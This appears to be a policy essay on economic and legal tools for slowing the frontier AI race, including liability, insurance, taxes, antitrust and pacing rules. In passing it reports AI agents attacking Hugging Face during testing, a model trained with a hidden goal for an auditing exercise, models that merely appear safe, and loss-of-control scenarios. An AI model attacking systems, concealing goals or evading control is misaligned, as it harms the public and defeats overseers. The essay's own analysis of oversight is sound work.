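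However, an insurer that covers $2 billion loses $2 billion whether an accident costs $2 billion or $20 trillion. It will try to prevent both, but it has no financial reason to try harder to prevent the larger one. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers every AI company may even prefer low safety standards, because its clients then lose fewer cases. Trout therefore favors strict liability for these catastrophes.

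### Can insurers judge the danger?

Insurers have sometimes judged rare disasters better than governments. A 1981 study inferred from American nuclear plants' insurance premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government-commissioned report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, later accident data showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

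Insurers have also missed some dangers entirely. Before September 11, 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought of, even when they are unsure of the odds, but not dangers that never occurred to them. It helps that many people have thought of AI catastrophes. But most people who understand frontier AI work for the companies an insurer would be inspecting, whereas an insurer that inspects nuclear plants can employ experienced nuclear engineers.

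Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted by Nolan, that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," to cover. By Trout's figures, American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion to cover unexpected losses of every kind, so a $20 trillion disaster would cost about 18 times what they could pay together.

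Trout agrees that nobody can sell insurance against human extinction, but expects that preventing smaller catastrophes will also help prevent the largest ones. This is plausible for a filter against pathogen design, which works equally well whether the pathogen would kill a thousand people or a billion. It is less convincing for loss of control, because the most dangerous model might have caused no earlier incidents.

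### How nuclear plants share the cost

The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made insurance compulsory, directed claims to the plants' operators and limited how much they could owe. Insurers formed a pool to provide this insurance. The government originally promised to pay for damage above the insured amount, but since 1975 the operators have had to pay much of that themselves.

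Under the current limits, a $50 billion accident would be paid for as follows:

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The plant's private insurance | $0.5 billion |
| All operators, at up to about $166 million for each of roughly 95 reactors | about $16 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress decides to help | about $34 billion |

The operators pay into the industry's pool only after an accident, and a careful operator owes as much per reactor as the one that caused the damage. The pool therefore does little to punish carelessness directly, but it gives every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. Each operator also has a strong incentive to avoid losing its own expensive reactor.

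That reason was not enough on its own. Trout notes that operators set up an effective body to police themselves only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, four years after Congress created the pool. That body once got a plant owner's chief executive fired by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

If five AI companies each had to contribute up to $10 billion after an accident at any of them, their pool could pay for $50 billion of damage. Each could then lose up to $10 billion from a rival's reckless release, so it would have a reason to object. The companies might also object to safe releases, since they compete for the same customers much more directly than nuclear plants do. The liability limit that makes nuclear accidents affordable for operators also leaves the public to bear the rest of the damage, just as bankruptcy would.

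Price-Anderson is also weak evidence that financial incentives can replace regulation, because commercial reactors in the United States need a federal licence and government inspectors visit them whether or not insurers do.

### A tax on expected harm

A government could avoid the problem of bankruptcy by charging a company before it releases a model. If a release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm to other people, the tax would be $100 million. A company that expected to earn $150 million would pay it and release the model, while one that expected to earn $50 million would not. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

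The tax has to roughly match the harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a tax lower than the harm leaves part of the harm unpriced. A regulator that estimated the chance of harm at 0.01 percent would charge only $10 million, and the company expecting to earn $50 million would go ahead.

Guerreiro and colleagues examine what happens when developers are more optimistic than regulators. A tax that the government collects only after harm occurs has the same weakness as liability. A developer that believes the chance of harm is 0.01 percent expects to pay $10 million, even if regulators have good reason to expect $100 million.

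A tax collected in advance can use the regulator's estimate instead. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, this approach fails mainly when a developer decides how many people should try a model before its full release. A larger test reveals more but exposes more people to harm. Optimistic developers want larger tests because they expect good results that will let them sell the model.

Suppose the best size for a test is 10,000 users. At a certain tax per user, a cautious developer might choose 10,000 users and an optimistic one might choose 50,000. A tax high enough to make the optimistic developer choose 10,000 might make the cautious one choose only 2,000. The regulator would need a different tax for each, but it doesn't know what they believe. If it asked, both would claim to be cautious, because cautious developers would pay less.

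A limit on the size of the test solves this. If the regulator allows at most 10,000 users, both developers choose 10,000, whatever they believe. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose two stages. The regulator first decides whether a model can go on sale immediately or needs a limited test, then uses the results of any test to approve the model or order its withdrawal. The policy works even if developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Anthropic's invitation-only release of Claude Mythos was a voluntary version of the first stage.

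A tax would work just as well in the second stage, but only because the regulator would set it at zero for an acceptable model and at the developer's entire revenue for an unacceptable one, which would in effect ban the unacceptable model.

The proposal also has weaknesses. It assumes that the regulator's beliefs are right, although a regulator can be too fearful or too friendly with the industry. It also assumes that a test with a few users is much less dangerous than a full release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the model had any customers, so a regulator would have to control some tests inside the company too. If a release cannot be reversed, the two stages become one, and the regulator either permits the release or forbids it.

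The conclusion also depends on how economists describe the problem. In the 2023 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and favored combining testing with liability.

### Paying a broker for the added risk

All these remedies except private lawsuits need a government to impose them, and no government can impose them on every country. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary alternative. A broker would help AI companies share compute, data and discoveries, charge them for the danger that sharing adds, and spend the money on alignment research.

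For example, two companies could together gain $10 billion by sharing some of their research, but finding each other, agreeing terms and checking that both sides comply would cost them $12 billion. The broker can arrange the deal cheaply. It estimates that the deal will bring AGI a month closer and raise the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.02 percentage points, so it charges $4 billion, the expected cost of that extra risk, and each company still gains $3 billion.

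The companies might be tempted to make their next deal without the broker. If they could now do so at no cost, each would save its $2 billion share of the fee, but the broker would exclude them from later deals, each worth $3 billion to them. In a small industry where companies expect to deal with each other for years, bypassing the broker would probably be unprofitable.

Kapelko builds on the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which rivals may deploy AI even though they expect to lose by doing so. If the broker's money makes safety research fast enough, rivals eventually stop making this choice. But some research meant for safety also makes AI more capable, and Kapelko shows that if too much of the money has this effect, arranging more deals makes the race more dangerous.

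The broker charges only for danger that its own deals create, so companies that never use it can race as fast as before and pay nothing. If the fee is correct, it covers just the harm that each deal adds, and the world becomes safer only if the research prevents more harm than that. The companies would also have to accept the broker's estimate of the danger, although they could refuse any deal whose price seemed too high.

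### The price of extinction

Liability might discourage a company from risking extinction, even though no court could enforce it afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a developer cannot know in advance whether a failure would kill everyone or leave survivors who could sue. In the paper's model, making the developer liable for twice what each of the two players would lose is enough to deter it from deploying at an expected loss. Liability affects the decision to deploy because only the first player pays it, whereas the shared loss from a catastrophe cancels out of that decision.

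The argument is sound, but the deterrent may be tiny. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1 percent chance of losing control of its model, and only one in ten such failures would leave a working court. The company then expects to pay at most $1.5 billion (0.001 × $1.5 trillion), even though the other nine in ten would kill everyone.

A tax, an insurance premium or a broker's fee is more promising, because someone can collect it in advance. The same is true of damages for a near miss. But the correct amount may be impossible to pay. At $1 million per life, a tenth of the American value, eight billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion:

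| Chance that a release kills everyone | Tax equal to the expected loss of life |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $800 million |

No AI company could pay the first amount, so the tax would in effect be a ban. Anthropic could earn the last in less than five days. To choose between them, a regulator would have to know whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in ten million, and nobody can measure it that precisely.

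A regulator that cannot tell these chances apart can still refuse permission until a company produces better evidence. It would have to decide how much evidence is enough, which is also difficult, but not turn its uncertainty into a price. Prices are better suited to break-ins, stolen model weights and other incidents that happen often enough to measure and leave a company able to pay. Charging companies for these could still lower the risk of extinction if it made them fix the weak containment and careless training that a more dangerous model could exploit.

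## Common rules for competing companies

A regulator can require all competing companies to provide better evidence before a release, so a careful company no longer loses customers to a careless one. In the earlier example, two companies earn 6 each if both are careful and 3 each if both are fast. If only one is fast, it earns 8 and the careful one earns 1. Suppose a law fines any fast company 3. If its rival is careful, a company then earns 5 by being fast and 6 by being careful. If its rival is fast, it earns 0 by being fast and 1 by being careful. Both companies therefore choose to be careful, neither pays the fine, and each earns 6 instead of 3.

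An executive can therefore both race to develop AI and ask for regulation without being a hypocrite. In the UChicago Harris account, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be why some AI leaders call for stricter rules while investing billions in development.

But a company can also ask for a rule in order to hurt its rivals. Suppose both companies are fast, and the leader already runs an expensive test that does little for safety. A law requiring the test would cost the leader nothing and drive away some of its rival's customers, so the leader might earn 4 and the rival 1. In both cases the leader's chief executive tells Congress that the industry needs safety rules, so the request is weak evidence of the motive. Better evidence is whether the rule would force the company to change its own behaviour, and whether companies that are behind want the rule too.

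### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition for an international framework to slow AI. Axios reports that they blame "intense competitive pressure" for preventing any company from slowing down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Gao's colleague Alex Zhao worried that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks, which is a reason to doubt that governments would slow AI development even if they could.

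In September, Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI development. Companies would first let outside evaluators work among their employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments because some of this is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

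Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he expects that an extra year or two of such work would greatly reduce the danger. Nobody has measured how much a year of research reduces it. Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later level of capability. If the true figure is much smaller, slowing down would help much less.

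In November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers examine models and can block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators get the access that employees have.
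4. Companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have kept up.

In June, Amodei had already asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November version of the proposal would also cover unreleased models, such as the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

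Amodei still expects competition to spread good practices without a law. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes others race too. Competition for recruits is also unlikely to slow any company down, since many talented researchers want to work on the most capable model.

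### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would do

The fourth part of Amodei's plan includes a wait that would last 60 to 90 days and is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

Suppose each new generation of models doubles the speed of research again, and the next generation takes six months to build at today's speed. During a wait, the company continues its research with the older models. The table shows how many months from now each generation would be finished, treating 14 days as half a month:

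| Wait | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| 14 days | 6 | 9.25 | 11 | 12 |
| 60 days | 6 | 10 | 12.5 | 14 |
| 90 days | 6 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 15 |

Without a wait, the company finishes the fourth generation about three weeks after the third. A 90-day wait doubles that to about six weeks. The wait doesn't affect the first generation, but it matters more as research speeds up and people have less time to examine each model. Even with the wait, each generation takes less time than the one before.

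Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace. In this example, a company that waited 90 days alone would fall almost four months behind an equal rival by the fourth generation, and it is not clear that its rivals are waiting. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The shorter voluntary wait fits the argument that companies will accept limits together that they refuse alone, but it also fits the simpler explanation that recommending a strict rule is easier than following one.

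A company could easily avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. If a 20 percent gain in capability triggers the wait, four successive gains of 15 percent would raise capability by about 75 percent without triggering it. A regulator would have to count the total gain since the last wait, using a measure of capability that companies couldn't manipulate. One candidate, which Amodei credits to OpenAI, is how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

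### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term to describe Amodei's November plan, Axios reported in December. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, also expresses suspicion of demands for aggressive regulation from someone with so much money at stake.

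Rules often protect large companies because compliance has a fixed cost. If a law cost each company $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than a tenth of a percent of its annualized third-quarter revenue, while a start-up with $100 million of revenue would pay half. Amodei's plan mostly avoids this problem, since a company that small cannot train a frontier model. The plan could still discourage someone with $10 billion who wanted to compete.

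Karpf has nearly the opposite worry, that the rules would be too weak to restrain Anthropic. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have an effect only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that government backing, he expects something closer to the relationship between Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen. He also worries about pay, since he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for one.

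The November plan meets the first objection better than the September one did, because its testers could legally stop a release. It doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators. A government could pay them from a levy on the companies and bar them for a few years from joining a company they had inspected. In his summary of *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned. That is a good reason not to let Amodei write the law, but someone else could write a law with the same five parts.

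The writer Cory Doctorow offered a more general explanation of capture in 2022. He argued that a hundred medium-sized companies struggle to agree on what to ask a government for, whereas a few giants can agree easily and have the profits to pay for lobbying. This suggests that any rule for frontier AI is at risk of capture from the start, since so few companies are involved. But breaking up the giants, his usual remedy, would put more companies in the race.

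Some of the evidence favors Amodei. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all supported his September proposal, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells them chips, opposed slowing down. If the plan mainly helped Anthropic against OpenAI and Google, their leaders should have opposed it. But the companies may all want protection from newcomers.

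Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies that obey the federal law should still be liable for harm. A company looking for legal protection would normally ask for the reverse on both points. But these positions are easy to hold before Congress has a bill to vote on, and a better test will be which changes Anthropic's lobbyists seek once there is a bill.

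### What rivals may agree without a law

Companies that want to slow down together could in principle sign a contract, but in the United States the obstacle is antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause could be treated as one, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and selling products.

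Courts have a reason to be suspicious when AI companies agree to spend less on new models, because the agreement would be just as profitable if AI posed no danger. Suppose five companies each spend $20 billion a year on new models, mostly to avoid losing customers to one another. If they agreed to spend half as much, they would together save $50 billion a year and keep the same customers, who would get worse models.

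Felstead considers a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a company whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other companies stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. The legal risk depends on who promises what to whom:

| How companies would pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
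| Each has a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test still restricts another's products |
| They promise one another to pause | Highest, because a court may refuse to consider the benefits for safety |

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies watch each other and slow down without a contract, which would put them in the first row. But most of what makes a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, notifications, checks and penalties, is also evidence of an illegal agreement.

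A safety defence might fail even if a court considered it. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks judges might treat a catastrophe that threatens outsiders differently, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages. If a court decided that a six-month slowdown had cost 50 million subscribers $5 a month each, triple damages would be $4.5 billion.

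Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (September 2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Although the suit doesn't prove that they agreed to anything, it gives their lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the speed of development with one another.

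AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

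Their suspicion is reasonable. As Felstead points out, obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so companies that want a binding limit don't need an exemption. An exemption would let the companies decide whether and how much to slow down, whom to include and when to stop. The argument for an exemption is that a law may come too late. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon, and Amodei feared in September that dangerous swarms of agents could be six to twelve months away. A temporary exemption that covered only specific limits, with officials present at the talks, would be much harder to abuse than the broad one the companies requested.

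*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about safety agreements. Most opposed an exemption from antitrust law, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. For example, the Justice Department could issue a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

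A letter from the Justice Department would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, but much useful cooperation carries less legal risk than a joint pause. For example, two companies can share a better filter against pathogen design without either having to sell less. Such cooperation also includes joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests.

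### Audits without a speed limit

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Five of the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) develop frontier models, and the sixth is the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. A company that breaks its promises faces no penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves room for federal legislation later, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier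 AI Safety* (2026).

Audits could prevent accidents. For example, an auditor might have asked why OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering an intrusion in July. But the Accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speeding up as it does now.

When a rule limits one kind of competition, companies tend to compete harder in other ways. Before 1978, American airlines could not freely cut fares, so they competed with more frequent flights and better meals. The same question applies to each possible rule for AI:

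| Rule | What it limits | How companies can still race |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secrecy | In any way they are willing to report |
| The White House Accord | Weak controls, but without penalties | By putting more compute into capability |
| Tests that can block a model | Training or release of models that fail | By moving faster between tests |
| Waiting period | Use of the newest model for AI research | By using older models, more staff and larger training runs |
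| Capability thresholds | Capability that has outgrown safety | By finishing the required safety work sooner |
| Limits on compute | The size of training runs and experiments | By finding more efficient methods |

Capability thresholds are unusual because they let a company get ahead by doing safety work. If crossing a threshold one month before a rival is worth $1 billion, a company should be willing to spend up to $1 billion to finish the safety work a month sooner. But it would gain just as much from a model that only appeared safe. Since METR doubts that current methods can rule out misalignment with confidence, a strict threshold might stop development for years, while a lenient one could allow a dangerous model.

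### Private regulators with a public licence

A government that wants to block dangerous models needs people who can recognise them, but AI companies pay such people far more than governments do. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a solution in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking models. The government would oversee a few regulators instead of writing detailed rules for the technology.

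AI companies might choose the most lenient regulator, as car owners in New York seem to have favored lenient inspection stations. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw the licences of regulators that fail. Suppose a licence is worth $1 billion in future profits, and a regulator could earn another $60 million a year by being lenient enough to attract one more client. Leniency is profitable unless it raises the yearly chance of losing the licence by at least 6 percentage points.

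The government could test private regulators by giving each one a model with a hidden fault and checking whether the regulator finds it. For catastrophes, it can't wait to see which regulator's clients have the most accidents. Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could only use the model as a customer would, without its weights or training data, so private regulators would probably need internal access to the companies they regulate.

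The government could also stop companies from choosing their regulator. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were assigned auditors at random. A common fund paid these auditors, and other people checked some of their readings. They were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. Random assignment would weaken the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark want, but regulators could still compete for licences, and the government could assign more companies to the regulators that found the most planted faults.

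Some checks would have to stay with the government. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, which asks for federal rules, lists resources that no private company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons. Without these, a private regulator might not recognise a dangerous answer from an AI model.

### Fewer companies, or a public one

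Governments could also change which companies compete. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, restricting compute can backfire when there are few companies. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda recommends both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

Mutual restraint would also be easier with fewer companies. If one company slows down and each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of following, the chance that all of them follow is 66 percent with four rivals and 81 percent with two.

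The main objection to reducing the number of AI companies is that it would concentrate power. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) show that the AI industry is already highly concentrated, from the layers that supply its technology upwards, and argue that an unregulated oligopoly harms the economy, national security, society and politics. They prefer rules set in advance to antitrust suits brought after the damage is done. A government that deliberately reduced the number of companies would need such rules even more, because customers would have fewer companies to choose from and the remaining companies could lobby together more easily. A flaw in one model would also affect a larger share of hospitals, banks and power companies.

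The other option in the economists' paper is a public project. A government laboratory that puts safety ahead of speed could be a safer route to advanced AI. It could also make private companies more cautious, because in the paper's model, rivals slow down when one competitor convincingly commits to caution. Switzerland is pursuing something similar, according to UChicago Harris.

The private companies would have to see the public laboratory as a serious competitor, and making it one would be expensive. Matching Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 would cost about $40 billion a year, considerably more than NASA's budget. A smaller laboratory could still do safety research and publish it for everyone.

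Public ownership also gives the government more control over what AI does. Anthropic was able to refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, but no company could have refused if the government had owned the most capable model. A public project would need protection from the president as well as from shareholders, perhaps through an independent board and courts that could hear complaints about how the government used the AI.

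### Competitors outside the rules

A law that binds every American company does not bind Chinese ones. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait delayed the fourth generation by almost four months, between a third and two thirds of that lead. The lead might shrink by less, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would also have to wait longer for new ones. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect the lead, and Mowshowitz supports three bills for this purpose.

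Models whose weights anyone can download cause a different problem. A government can require a foreign company to pass tests before it sells a service to Americans, but it can't recall weights that are already on people's computers, and users can remove the safeguards. If open models match a dangerous capability nine months after the leaders reach it, rules against misuse delay it by nine months at most. That could be long enough to repair many of the software flaws a model can find, but it is probably too short to prepare for a new kind of pathogen.

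Rules against loss of control work somewhat better, because the greatest danger probably comes from the most capable systems. Slowing the leaders therefore delays the danger until followers reach the same level, and by then the followers could use any safety methods the leaders had published.

The other remedies also have gaps. An antitrust exemption would not bring Chinese companies into an agreement, and customers might switch to those companies during a long pause. Merging American companies would not reduce the number of Chinese ones. The Chinese government might see a public American project as a weapons program and speed up its own work.

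An agreement between the two governments would fill more of these gaps, but each would have to check that the other was complying. Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting incidents. The hotline is useful but does not limit anything. The governments might be able to check a limit on very large training runs, since these need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. A 90-day wait would be much harder to check, because a small group of engineers could use a new model to improve the next one without anyone outside the building noticing.
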